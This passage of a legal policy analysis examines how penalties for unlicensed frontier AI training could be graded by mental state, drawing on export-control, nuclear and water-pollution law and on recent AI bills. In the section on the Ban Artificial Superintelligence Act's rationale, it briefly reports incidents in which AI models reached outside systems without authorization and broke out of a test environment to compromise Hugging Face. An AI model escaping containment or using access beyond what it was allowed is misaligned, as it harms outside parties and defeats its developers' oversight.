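Section 4819 lets Commerce set standards for civil penalty amounts, based on factors such as seriousness, culpability and cooperation. The standards for settlements are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*, last revised in September 2024. According to the supplement, many violations are isolated, or result from a good-faith misreading of the rules or simple carelessness. If there are no aggravating factors, officials will often close such a case or send a warning letter.

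In more serious cases, the head of the enforcement office decides whether the violation was "egregious". The most important considerations are willfulness or recklessness, awareness of the conduct, and harm to the purposes of the export controls. To judge willfulness and recklessness, officials consider whether the company knew it was breaking the law, ignored warning signs or hid what it was doing, and how senior the people involved were. To judge awareness, they look at what managers actually knew and what they would have known with reasonable care. The guidelines therefore cover almost the whole range from negligence to willfulness, although none of these states appears in the statute's civil penalty provision.

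The highest starting figure for the penalty depends on whether the violation is judged egregious and whether the company reported itself. The table applies the guidelines to the example run, using its $500 million computing cost as the transaction value.

| | The company disclosed the violation | Commerce found it some other way |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Half the transaction value: $250 million | The full transaction value: $500 million |
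| Egregious | Half the statutory maximum: $500 million | The statutory maximum: $1 billion |

Officials can then raise or lower the figure, but never above the statutory maximum. They give credit for a good compliance program, exceptional cooperation and fixing the problem. They also consider whether Commerce would probably have granted a license if the company had applied. An AI agency would need to handle that factor carefully, since a developer could skip the application and argue afterwards that its safeguards would have passed.

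Two of the boxes contain the same figure because the statutory maximum for a large transaction is twice its value. A company that deliberately trained without a license and then confessed would have the same $500 million ceiling on its starting figure as one that miscounted and did not come forward. That seems too lenient toward the first company, but rewarding confession has some merit where most of the evidence is in the violator's own job logs. Commerce also treats a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor.

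The main advantage of this approach is that the agency can match penalties to blame without proving a mental state to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt. It can also distinguish recklessness from ordinary carelessness, which section 309 of the Clean Water Act does not do. However, the penalties are less predictable. The figures in the table are only maximums, the guidelines do not entitle companies to any particular settlement, and Commerce can rewrite the guidelines without going back to Congress. A future administration that disliked AI licensing could reduce the penalties to very little. Congress could limit that risk by setting a statutory minimum penalty for reckless and willful violations.

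### Both tracks at once: Cadence Design Systems

In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, a California company that makes software and hardware for designing computer chips, settled criminal and civil cases over the same sales to a customer in China. The customer used the name Central South CAD Center, an alias of the National University of Defense Technology. The Commerce Department had put the university on the Entity List, its list of restricted foreign parties, in February 2015 because of supercomputers it believed had a role in nuclear weapons work. After that, Cadence needed a license for every sale to the university.

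The evidence of knowledge was strong. According to the Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, Cadence's export control officer told staff by email on the day of the listing that sales to the university would need licenses. Three months later, the company's head of sales in China told colleagues to use only the alias when writing in English, because the subject was "too sensitive". Employees installed equipment on the university's campus, and some of them concealed the customer's identity from Cadence's compliance staff.

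The civil case did not require proof of all this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* lists 61 violations. Fifty-six concern exports, attempted exports and loans, worth about $45.3 million in total, that Cadence's Chinese subsidiary made with "reason to know" who the customer was. Like the Model Penal Code, the export regulations treat awareness that a fact is highly probable as knowledge of it. Officials can infer that awareness from conscious disregard of the facts. Two more violations concern products that Cadence transferred, or tried to transfer, to a Chinese company related to the original customer after Cadence had stopped selling to that customer.

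The remaining three charges involve no mental state. Gaps in Cadence's systems let three other listed companies keep downloading its software, even though Cadence had already ended its dealings with them and withheld the keys they needed to use most of what they downloaded. These were still violations, but they would probably have gone unpenalized if the law punished only willful ones.

In the criminal case, the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) required Cadence to admit that the conduct was knowing and willful. The company agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate the export laws and to accept three years' probation. Instead of the $1 million maximum in section 4819, the parties used the general federal fines statute, which allows up to twice the gain from a crime, or about $90.6 million here. They set the fine 20% below that amount in return for the company's partial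 cooperation and the changes it had made.

Each agency then gave Cadence credit for part of what it paid the other:

| | Amount agreed | Amount owed after credits |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $72,488,508 | $47,656,000 |
| Forfeiture | $45,305,317 | $45,305,317 |
| Civil penalty | $95,312,000 | $47,656,000 |
| Total | $213,105,825 | $140,617,317 |

Cadence owed about three times the value of the illegal exports. The civil penalty alone was slightly more than twice that value, which suggests that Commerce treated the case as egregious.

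The benefit of running the criminal and civil tracks together is that Commerce could still have imposed a civil penalty on Cadence, on the same facts, if the criminal case had failed because a jury doubted that anyone knew the sales were illegal. An AI bill should also specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. Cadence's sales staff knew things that its lawyers in California say they discovered only in September 2020. The plea agreement made the company responsible for the acts of its employees and agents, including those who had withheld information from its compliance department.

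### Atomic energy: willfulness and hostile intent

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 governs civilian nuclear power in the United States, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues the licenses. Section 2131 of Title 42 is about as close as federal law comes to a model for a training license. It prohibits building, possessing, using, importing or exporting a nuclear "utilization or production facility" without a license. The phrase covers power reactors and plants that produce materials such as plutonium. Section 2077 has a similar rule for the materials.

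Section 2131 does not mention the violator's mental state, which matters only in choosing the penalty. Under section 2272 of the U.S. Code, *Violation of specific sections*, a person who willfully violates section 2131 faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. If the person intended to injure the United States or to give any foreign nation an advantage, the maximum rises to life in prison and a $20,000 fine. The prosecutor has to prove that intent, but not that any injury or advantage resulted.

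Section 2273 covers willful violations of the Act's other provisions and of certain regulations and orders. The U.S. Code's *Violation of sections* sets a maximum of two years in prison and a $5,000 fine, or 20 years and $20,000 if the violator had the same hostile intent. Congress thus separated operating a reactor without a license from lesser breaches, which section 309 does not do for pollution. Section 2273 also has a special offense for directors, officers and employees of firms that build reactors or supply their parts. Those who knowingly and willfully break the rules in a way that could seriously weaken an important safety component face up to two years in prison and a fine of up to $25,000 a day.

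The fines in these sections are very small compared with the prison terms, and $10,000 would matter little to most companies that can afford a reactor. In practice, the general statute on fines raises the maximum, as it did for Cadence. A new licensing law should still set fines that make sense without that statute, if only because executives and their lawyers will read the penalty section first.

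Violating the ban on atomic weapons in section 2122 carries a separate, much heavier penalty of 25 years to life in prison and a fine of up to $2 million. If someone dies as a result, a life sentence is mandatory. Yet the required mental state is lower than for an unlicensed reactor. Section 2122 applies to anyone who "knowingly" takes part in making, acquiring or possessing an atomic weapon, so not knowing that it was illegal is no defense. This reverses the usual pattern, in which a heavier sentence requires a more blameworthy state of mind. The likely explanation is that nobody who knows he is helping to build an atomic weapon could reasonably think he needs no permission.

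Developers of a frontier model get much less warning that they may need a license, because many training runs are legal and a run just above the threshold looks almost the same as one just below it. The weapons offense is therefore a poor precedent for punishing unlicensed training severely without proof that the developer knew about the license requirement.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and careless disregard

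Careless violations are subject to civil penalties under section 2282. The Commission can impose up to $100,000 for each violation of the licensing rules, a limit that inflation adjustments had raised to $372,240 by January 2025. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so the example run would cost the company up to about $33.5 million over 90 days. This is more than five times the Clean Water Act figure, but only about the cost of six days of computing.

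Under its enforcement policy, the Commission assigns most violations to one of four severity levels, with Level I the most serious. Level IV violations normally bring no civil penalty, and the base penalty at Level III is half that at Level I. Willfulness can move a violation to a more serious level. For example, a wrong reading in an inspection record might lead only to a notice if it was an innocent mistake, but could bring a penalty if a technician made it up.

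The policy uses "willfulness" broadly, to cover deliberate violations and careless disregard but not ordinary negligence. Careless disregard means reckless indifference to whether a requirement exists, what it means or whether it applies. A typical case is someone who knows that an action might be a violation and goes ahead without checking.

Suppose that on day 20 of the example run the manager reads the engineer's warning about the threshold, is unsure whether the law covers this kind of training, and lets the run continue without asking a lawyer. Under its policy, the Commission could treat this violation as willful because the manager showed careless disregard. A criminal court would usually require more than careless disregard to find that someone acted "willfully." An AI bill should avoid this double meaning by using "recklessly" for the manager's conduct and "willfully" only for people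 who know they are breaking the law.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets a higher bar for penalizing individuals than for penalizing companies. Its deliberate misconduct rule, 10 CFR 50.5, covers employees and contractors who do something they know will cause a violation. The Commission can ban them from licensed work, but not for careless disregard alone. It may therefore fine a company for a manager's careless disregard without being able to ban the manager under this rule.

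Nuclear regulation also has cases that led to both civil and criminal enforcement. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's lid. The Commission proposed a civil penalty of $5.45 million in 2005. The next year, the plant's operator agreed to pay $28 million to resolve a criminal case, which concerned false statements to the Commission about the plant's condition rather than the carelessness that had let the corrosion spread.

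### Why only the Clean Water Act makes negligence a crime

The table shows how the three statutes penalize first offenses. The civil amounts include the January 2025 inflation adjustment, and the criminal fines are the amounts stated in the statutes.

| Statute | Mental state | Type of penalty | Maximum fine or civil penalty | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Water Act | None | Civil | $68,445 a day for each violation | None |
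| Clean Water Act | Negligence | Misdemeanor | $25,000 a day | One year |
| Clean Water Act | Knowledge | Felony | $50,000 a day | Three years |
| Clean Water Act | Knowledge of the violation and of imminent danger | Felony | $250,000; $1 million for an organization | 15 years |
| Export Control Reform Act | None | Civil | $374,474 or twice the transaction, whichever is greater, for each violation | None |
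| Export Control Reform Act | Willfulness | Felony | $1 million | 20 years |
| Atomic Energy Act | None | Civil | $372,240 a day for each violation | None |
| Atomic Energy Act, unlicensed facility or material | Willfulness | Felony | $10,000 | Ten years |
| Atomic Energy Act, unlicensed facility or material | Willfulness with hostile intent | Felony | $20,000 | Life |
| Atomic Energy Act, other provisions | Willfulness | Felony | $5,000 | Two years |
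| Atomic Energy Act, other provisions | Willfulness with hostile intent | Felony | $20,000 | 20 years |
| Atomic Energy Act, atomic weapons | Knowledge | Felony | $2 million | Life, with a minimum of 25 years |

A careless polluter can go to prison for a year, but a careless exporter or reactor operator cannot be imprisoned under these statutes. The difference is hard to explain by danger alone, because the harm from a careless export or reactor error may be much worse. A reactor accident, for example, could do more damage than almost any spill.

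Part of the explanation may be that the forbidden act can look innocent. Shipping a signal generator to a customer is ordinary business, and whether it is illegal depends on technical classifications and a list of names that changes often. It would be harsh to imprison a shipping clerk for missing an entry. People who handle industrial waste have more reason to expect rules. But this cannot explain the Atomic Energy Act, since everybody who runs a reactor knows that the government regulates it closely.

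History helps explain why export-control and atomic energy law focus on deliberate violations, while water pollution law also punishes negligence. Congress wrote its first atomic energy law in 1946, when spying was a major concern, and export controls also grew out of wartime and Cold War fears of helping an enemy. Legislators mainly had deliberate offenders in mind. In water pollution law, an 1899 statute had already made it a misdemeanor to dump refuse into navigable waters, and courts convicted companies under it without proof of any fault. Compared with that standard, the negligence requirement Congress adopted in 1972 was a concession to defendants.

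The agencies also have different ways to pressure careless companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power plants and can order a reactor to shut down, at great cost to its owner. The Commerce Department can cut an exporter off from foreign customers. EPA oversees far more sites, many of them small, and it cannot threaten to revoke the permit of a business that discharges waste without ever applying for one. The managers of such a business may take only the threat of a criminal record seriously.

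Frontier developers look more like reactor operators in this respect, because they are few, well funded and likely to need permission again for their next model. Civil penalties for carelessness are therefore easier to rely on, if they are large enough. They are weaker against a developer that never enters the licensing system. The agency has no license to suspend, and if the company has little money left after paying for the training run, even a $1 billion civil penalty may not worry the people who decided to go ahead.

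## What AI laws and bills say about mental state

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would threaten those people with up to 20 years in prison, and a prosecutor would have to prove only recklessness. Few other AI laws or bills go nearly that far. Most impose only monetary penalties, on companies rather than individuals, and barely address mental state.

### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid

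Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the bill on September 23, 2026, as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. It would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the term covers any system that beats human performance in most cognitive tasks or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors appear to have narrowed the definition before introducing the bill, because their earlier summary also covered systems that only match human performance.

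A second ban would reach less capable systems. Del Schlangen, in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the bill as defining a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of them. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The bill also prohibits using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

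The rules for "advanced" AI are the closest to a training license. According to Stan, the sponsors define advanced systems as those trained with 10^25 or more operations. Work on them would stop at once and could resume only when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. A company would then need a federal charter to build or sell them. The example run is 30 times the 10^25 threshold and would reach it on day 3.

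Because the department could change this threshold, a company could start a lawful run and find halfway through that it needed a charter. A drafter who copies this power should delay each change long enough for companies to finish or stop their current runs.

### Prison for recklessness

According to Tom's Guide, the 20-year maximum would apply to "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly violate the law." They could also face fines.

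In the example run, the manager reads the engineer's warning on day 20, realizes that the company may well need a license, and carries on without asking anyone. He would risk at most a year in prison under the Clean Water Act's tiers and probably none under export-control or atomic energy law, but under this bill's standard he could go to prison for 20 years.

That assumes the offense covers the manager. Reason describes the company decision-makers as policymakers at federally chartered AI companies, which would exclude anyone at a company that trains without a charter. The manager is still covered if "unaffiliated" means outside any chartered company. But if it means acting alone, he may belong to neither group, and courts tend to read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favor. A licensing law should avoid this ambiguity by applying the offense to anyone who directs or authorizes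 the training, whether or not the company has a license.

Employees could face ten-year bans from the industry, according to Wilkins. Companies could lose their authorization to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation, according to Tom's Guide. In the example, the company might forfeit the model itself. That would probably deter it more than a fine, because it would lose what it broke the law to get.

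The harshest sanction for a company is what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* says this would force the company to dissolve, cancel its charter and permanently end its business. The sponsors' summary lists no mental state requirement for this penalty. Under federal banking law, by contrast, a national bank can forfeit its charter if its directors knowingly break the banking laws or knowingly let others do so (12 U.S.C. 93). A licensing law should require at least knowledge among a company's leaders before a court dissolves the company, because dissolution also hurts employees and investors who had no part in the decision.

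The penalties in the summary would also apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans. Attempts fit awkwardly with recklessness, because people ordinarily attempt things on purpose. An executive who books 98,000 chips for a run that he knows needs a license has arguably attempted the offense. It would be odd to say the same of one who books them before deciding how large the run will be. The bill should define attempts separately and require purpose.

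### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Sanders and Casar describe the bill's 20-year maximum as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But a person who knowingly helps to make an atomic weapon faces at least 25 years and possibly life, so the bill's maximum is below the existing minimum. The comparison also leaves out mental state, since recklessness isn't enough for the weapons offense.

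The 20-year figure has closer matches in export and nuclear law. It is the maximum for willful export violations and for lesser violations of the Atomic Energy Act committed with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Both offenses require a much more blameworthy state of mind than recklessness. The nuclear offense most like training without a charter is running a reactor without a license, which requires willfulness and carries up to ten years. The bill doubles that prison term and requires only recklessness, which is two steps below willfulness.

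The sponsors could reply that superintelligence might kill far more people than any reactor, so consciously taking that risk is worse than deliberately skipping a reactor license. This is a reasonable argument for punishing recklessness severely under the ban on superintelligence. It is much weaker for the pause on advanced systems, which would cover every training run above 10^25 operations, however harmless the resulting model. The summary gives the same 20-year maximum for violating the ban or the pause.

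### Arguments for and against the bill

Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. When the sponsors announced it, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI," which is nearly word for word the first of the six forbidden traits. They also said that current models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another of the six. Schlangen cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. The bill covers systems that automate research as well as those that "greatly" accelerate it, though one could dispute whether METR's estimate shows the latter.

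A recklessness standard makes this problem worse. An executive who has read METR's estimate can hardly deny knowing of a risk that the company's model has a forbidden trait. Because the bill also bans possession, the executive could be reckless for keeping a model trained lawfully before the bill passed, unless the law allowed time to modify or delete it.

Recklessness is easier to apply to the charter requirement. An executive can compare the planned number of operations with 10^25 to see how close the run will come, but has no similar way to check whether a system "could lead to" superintelligence. If Congress wants to ban traits that are this hard to define, it could require knowledge for that offense and keep recklessness for the charter requirement. Alternatively, it could criminalize keeping a system after the department has formally ruled that it has a forbidden trait.

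Other critics worry more about the regulator. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a column on a conservative site, accepts that advanced AI could threaten freedom and security but doubts that the federal government can manage it. It cites the losses of the Postal Service and Amtrak but concedes that these don't prove an AI regulator would fail. Its more serious objection is that a cabinet department could use its power over AI models for political ends. The criminal penalties would add to that power, because a department that can change the threshold, withhold a charter and refer executives for prosecution could put great pressure on a company the administration dislikes. Requiring proof of a higher mental state would limit this somewhat, because prosecutors would need evidence of what each executive actually knew.

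The sponsors mainly argue that companies are losing control of their systems. According to MeriTalk, Sanders's office points to incidents in 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached outside systems without authorization. In one incident, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The office adds that major AI companies have talked of pausing if development outran their safeguards but have done nothing meaningful to back this up. Some people in the industry agree. The Los Angeles Times quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games."

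These incidents give some support to a recklessness tier. If the companies did not intend their models to break into other people's systems, a law that punished only willful violations would miss executives who saw a similar danger and went ahead. But the incidents are evidence about how companies test and contain models. They don't show that anyone would train a model without a required license, or that the maximum penalty for recklessness should be 20 years rather than, say, three.

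### Where the bill stands

Tom's Guide reports that the bill is still in committee. It will lapse when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it under new numbers. Its prospects in the House and Senate have improved since September, when the Los Angeles Times said it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Wilkins, writing after the November elections, describes an incoming Democratic majority but is unsure whether more moderate Democrats will support the bill.

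Casar may try a narrower bill first. According to Reason, he said in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill. Schlangen objects that the existing bill uses the term only once and never defines it. If a shorter bill kept the same penalties and also lacked a definition, executives could face 20 years in prison for recklessly doing something the law didn't clearly describe.

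President Trump, who told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence," could also veto any version. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### Other federal bills

S. 2938, introduced by Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri in 2025, would require the Department of Energy to test the most powerful systems. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, companies that failed to comply would owe at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no mental state for this penalty. Unlike the civil penalties in the older statutes, the $1 million is a minimum, so a company that misread the rules in good faith would owe at least $90 million after 90 days. The agency could demand more from a company that defied it, but it could not charge an innocent one less than the minimum. In *Iran Air*, by contrast, the court required Commerce to justify imposing the maximum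 penalty on an airline that had made an innocent mistake.

Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk," and the government could impose civil or criminal penalties if the company did not comply, WLRN reports. An order of this kind settles most arguments about mental state. If an official serves one on day 10 of the example run and the chips are still running on day 11, the managers can't plausibly say they didn't know they had to stop. But the agency has to know about a run before it can issue an order, so a licensing law also needs an offense that applies without one, to cover companies that train in secret.

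The draft Great American AI Act provides for daily civil penalties, which would have to be large to matter to a company that spends $5.6 million a day on computing.

### State laws and bills

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and has no criminal penalties. A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for failing to publish required documents, failing to report a serious safety incident or departing from its own safety framework. Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the attorney general doesn't have to prove any mental state.

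False statements are an exception. The law forbids materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk, but excuses those the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This is close to a negligence standard, because a company that was honest and careful owes no penalty. A licensing law could treat errors in an application the same way.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on civil penalties. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million in 2025, but the governor negotiated them down. For the company in the example, $1 million pays for a little over four hours of computing. Penalties of this size may be enough to make a company publish a document, but they would be far too small to enforce a license.

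An earlier and broader California bill, SB 1047, at first required developers to certify their safety measures under penalty of perjury. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Critics had said that engineers might go to jail for failing to foresee how someone would misuse a model. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so nobody would go to jail for an honest mistake. He was right about the law, but he removed the perjury provision anyway. The drafters of a licensing law should expect the same objection and put the required mental state right beside each criminal penalty, where it is easy to find.

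Tennessee's SB 1493 takes almost the opposite approach to California's. As introduced in December 2025, it would make it a Class A felony to knowingly train an AI system to do things such as encourage suicide, give emotional support in open-ended conversation or act as a companion. Second-degree murder is in the same class, which carries 15 to 60 years in prison. The bill has no computing threshold or license, so it would apply to small companies as well as large ones.

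The word "knowingly" does little to narrow this offense. Anyone who trains a general-purpose chatbot knows that some lonely people will confide in it and that it will answer kindly, so a prosecutor could argue that the developer knowingly trained it to give emotional support. The developer would answer that this was not the aim, and a court would have to decide whether the aim matters. The bill also sets the same sentencing range for encouraging suicide and for keeping someone company, although the first is far worse.

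### The European Union and Canada

The EU does not license training, but a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks if training its model takes more than 10^25 operations. Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model for "intentionally or negligently" breaking the rules, withholding information or refusing access to the model. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, which is more than the cost of the example run. The Commission has had this power since August 2026.

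Like the Clean Water Act of 1972, Article 101 of the EU AI Act puts careless and deliberate violations in a single tier. When setting a fine under it, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation. Intent is not on that list, although it is a listed factor in Article 99, which covers fines by national authorities on other AI businesses. The Commission can probably treat intent as part of gravity, but a drafter who adopts this model should say so in the text.

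Unlike the American civil penalties, Article 101 requires at least negligence. A company that broke the rules only because its compute meter had a hidden fault would owe nothing. But negligence may be easy to prove. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a case about similar fines under EU data-protection law, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it realized that it was breaking the rules. The company's management did not need to know about the conduct either. If the court reads Article 101 the same way, a frontier developer will find it hard to plead ignorance of a published threshold.

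Canada came closer to a full set of tiers. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a larger bill from 2022, would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems. The bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. It had three kinds of penalty:

- **Administrative penalties:** sums that the government could impose without a prosecution, with the details left to later regulations.
- **Regulatory offenses:** fines for breaching the Act's duties, up to the greater of C$10 million or 3% of global revenue for a company. The prosecutor did not have to prove fault, but a defendant who proved due diligence would be acquitted.
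- **True crimes:** up to five years less a day in prison for an individual, and fines of up to the greater of C$25 million or 5% of global revenue for a company. One of these crimes was making an AI system available while knowing, or being reckless as to whether, it was likely to cause serious harm, if it then did so.

The middle tier is a useful alternative to the Clean Water Act's negligence offense. Both excuse a company that took proper care, but in Canada the company would have had to prove that it had. Putting the burden on the company makes sense for unlicensed training, because the company holds the job logs and internal messages that would show how carefully it counted. An American drafter would have to be more cautious about shifting the burden of proof in a criminal case, but could do it more easily for a civil penalty.

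Critics complained that the Canadian bill left too much to future regulations, including which systems counted as high-impact. Without those regulations, a company could not know whether most of the duties applied to it. A licensing law that sets its threshold as a number of computing operations would not have this problem.

### The 2024 model licensing bill

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published one of the first full drafts of an American licensing law in April 2024. Its Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act would have created a Frontier AI Systems Administration and required permits for the riskiest systems. The draft sorted AI systems into four levels of concern, with stricter rules at the higher levels.

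The levels separate dangerous systems from harmless ones, which the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act's single 20-year maximum does not. But a system's danger doesn't show how blameworthy its developer is. A company can deliberately skip a permit for a model that turns out to be harmless, or take every care and still miscount the operations used to train a dangerous one. A drafter who borrows the levels still has to decide how the penalty at each level should change with mental state.

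### Which texts grade by mental state

The table gives the heaviest penalty in each text that ties a specific penalty to a mental state or imposes one without any.

| Law or bill | Mental state | Heaviest penalty | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Recklessness | 20 years in prison | Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals |
| S. 2938 | None | At least $1 million a day | Whoever fails to comply |
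| California SB 53 | None for most duties | $1 million per violation | Large developers |
| New York RAISE Act | None for most duties | $1 million, then $3 million | Large developers |
| Tennessee SB 1493 | Knowledge | 60 years in prison | Anyone who trains the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Negligence or intent | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Model providers |
| Canada's lapsed bill | Knowledge or recklessness, with serious harm | Five years less a day in prison; for a company, 5% of revenue or C$25 million | Individuals and companies |

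Only Canada's bill has clear tiers in which the penalty rises with fault. S. 2938 and Article 101 each put every degree of fault in one tier, and so do the California and New York laws for most duties. Tennessee's bill also has a single criminal tier, but it requires knowledge. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has many kinds of penalty, but they seem to depend more on who the offender is than on what the offender knew.

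Three of these texts attach their heaviest penalty to a lower mental state than the older statutes usually require for a long sentence. Those statutes usually require willfulness or knowledge of an imminent danger to someone. Tennessee's bill would allow 60 years for knowledge alone, without requiring danger to anyone. The other two require at least recklessness for a prison sentence, but Canada's bill kept the maximum under five years and required that serious harm had occurred.

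A licensing law is meant to stop a dangerous training run before anyone gets hurt, so it can't simply copy Canada's requirement of harm. If it punishes recklessness that causes no harm, it needs some other limit on the offense. The most practical limit is a fixed number of operations, with a prison term well below 20 years.

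## Setting civil penalties that need no proof of fault

Setting the license threshold at a fixed number of operations also keeps the lowest tier simple. To collect a civil penalty, the government has to show that a run passed the threshold and that the developer had no license. What the managers knew or intended affects only the size of the penalty.

### Arguments for and against strict liability

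The main advantage is that violations are easier to prove. The agency can rely on records of the run, whereas finding witnesses to a manager's state of mind may take longer than the 90 days of the example run.

Strict liability also gives developers a reason to keep measuring carefully. A negligence rule would let a company stop improving its meters once a court would call them reasonable, but under strict liability any error it fails to catch may still cost it money. A company whose estimate is close to the threshold will therefore want to leave a wider margin or apply for the license. Because a civil penalty doesn't carry the stigma of a crime, imposing one on a blameless company is also easier to defend than convicting it.

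Courts have given another reason in cases under section 311 of the Clean Water Act, which is separate from the general penalties in section 309 and makes owners and operators strictly liable for oil spills. André (2020), in *A Canary in a Coal Mine*, explains that judges see the spill penalties as a way to make the oil industry, rather than the public, pay for pollution its business is bound to cause. This argument is weaker for AI training, since an unlicensed run may harm nobody and leave nothing to clean up.

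The objection to strict liability is that it is unfair to careful companies. André cites a 1975 case in which General Motors was liable for oil that vandals had released, and a later case against the owner of a pipeline that an unknown vessel had struck. A penalty does little to deter a company that has already taken every sensible precaution. Developers have more control than pipeline owners because they choose the size of their training runs, but the meter that measures a run can fail even when the developer has been careful.

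Defenders of strict liability reply that the amount of the penalty can still reflect fault, as *Iran Air* illustrates. In oil-spill cases, judges must also consider the violator's efforts to limit the damage and any other penalty for the same incident. This answers most of the objection if the law sets no high minimum, but a careful company still can't predict what a judge will choose. Congress could add a low cap for honest errors, but the parties would then argue about whether the error was honest, which would make the tier somewhat less simple. Making the company prove that it took care would limit this problem.

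### How section 311 raises the civil maximum

Section 311(b)(7) shows how a civil penalty can rise with fault. In the text printed in the U.S. Code, the ordinary maximum is $25,000 a day or $1,000 per barrel of oil. If the spill resulted from "gross negligence or willful misconduct", the maximum is $3,000 per barrel and the minimum is $100,000. A company that was merely negligent faces the same maximum as one that did nothing wrong, so the government must prove fault only when it seeks the higher penalty.

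Charging by the barrel also ties the penalty to the size of the violation. A licensing law could do the same by charging for each 10^24 operations above the threshold. A developer that overshot by 1% would pay for one unit, while the company in the example would pay for 200. Small errors would lead to small penalties without anyone examining the developer's state of mind.

### Deepwater Horizon

The largest test of section 311 began on April 20, 2010, when oil and gas burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days.

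BP resolved the criminal case first. It pleaded guilty to 14 counts, including 11 of felony manslaughter, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*. In January 2013, a judge sentenced the company to pay $4 billion and serve five years' probation. BP admitted that its two senior supervisors on the rig had negligently caused the deaths and the spill. Callus reports in *BP pleads guilty to oil spill felony; to pay extra $4.5 billion* that the Clean Water Act count was only a misdemeanor.

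The plea left the civil penalty open. In September 2014 Judge Carl Barbier ruled that BP had been more than negligent (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2014). He held that a series of negligent decisions, several of them made to save money, together amounted to an extreme departure from reasonable care and a conscious disregard of known risks. He found Transocean, the rig's owner, merely negligent, partly because its crew had little time to react, while BP had been able to consider its choices. Managers of a training run have weeks to reconsider, so a court could add up their small failures in the same way.

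The finding raised BP's maximum penalty from $1,100 to $4,300 a barrel, after inflation adjustments. JURIST's *Federal judge finds BP bears majority of responsibility for Deepwater Horizon disaster* (2014) cites an estimate that the company's liability could reach $18 billion, but nobody yet knew how many barrels would count. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2015) addressed the size of the spill in a separate segment of the trial, and Barbier concluded that 3.19 million barrels had entered the Gulf. That made the maximum about $13.7 billion, compared with $3.5 billion if BP had been only negligent.

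BP settled in 2015, before Barbier set a penalty. It agreed to pay the federal government and five states $20.8 billion, including a Clean Water Act penalty of $5.5 billion. That penalty was 40% of the maximum, but about $2 billion more than a court could have imposed without the finding of gross negligence, so the higher tier affected the settlement.

Three other companies with a stake in the well or the rig also paid:

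| Company | Role | Finding about fault | Civil Clean Water Act outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | Ran the drilling and held the main share of the lease | Gross negligence and willful misconduct | $5.5 billion, by settlement |
| Transocean | Owned the rig | Negligence | $1 billion, by settlement |
| Anadarko | Held 25% of the lease | Not negligent | $159 million, set by the court |
| MOEX | Held a smaller share of the lease | None; it settled before trial | $90 million, by settlement |

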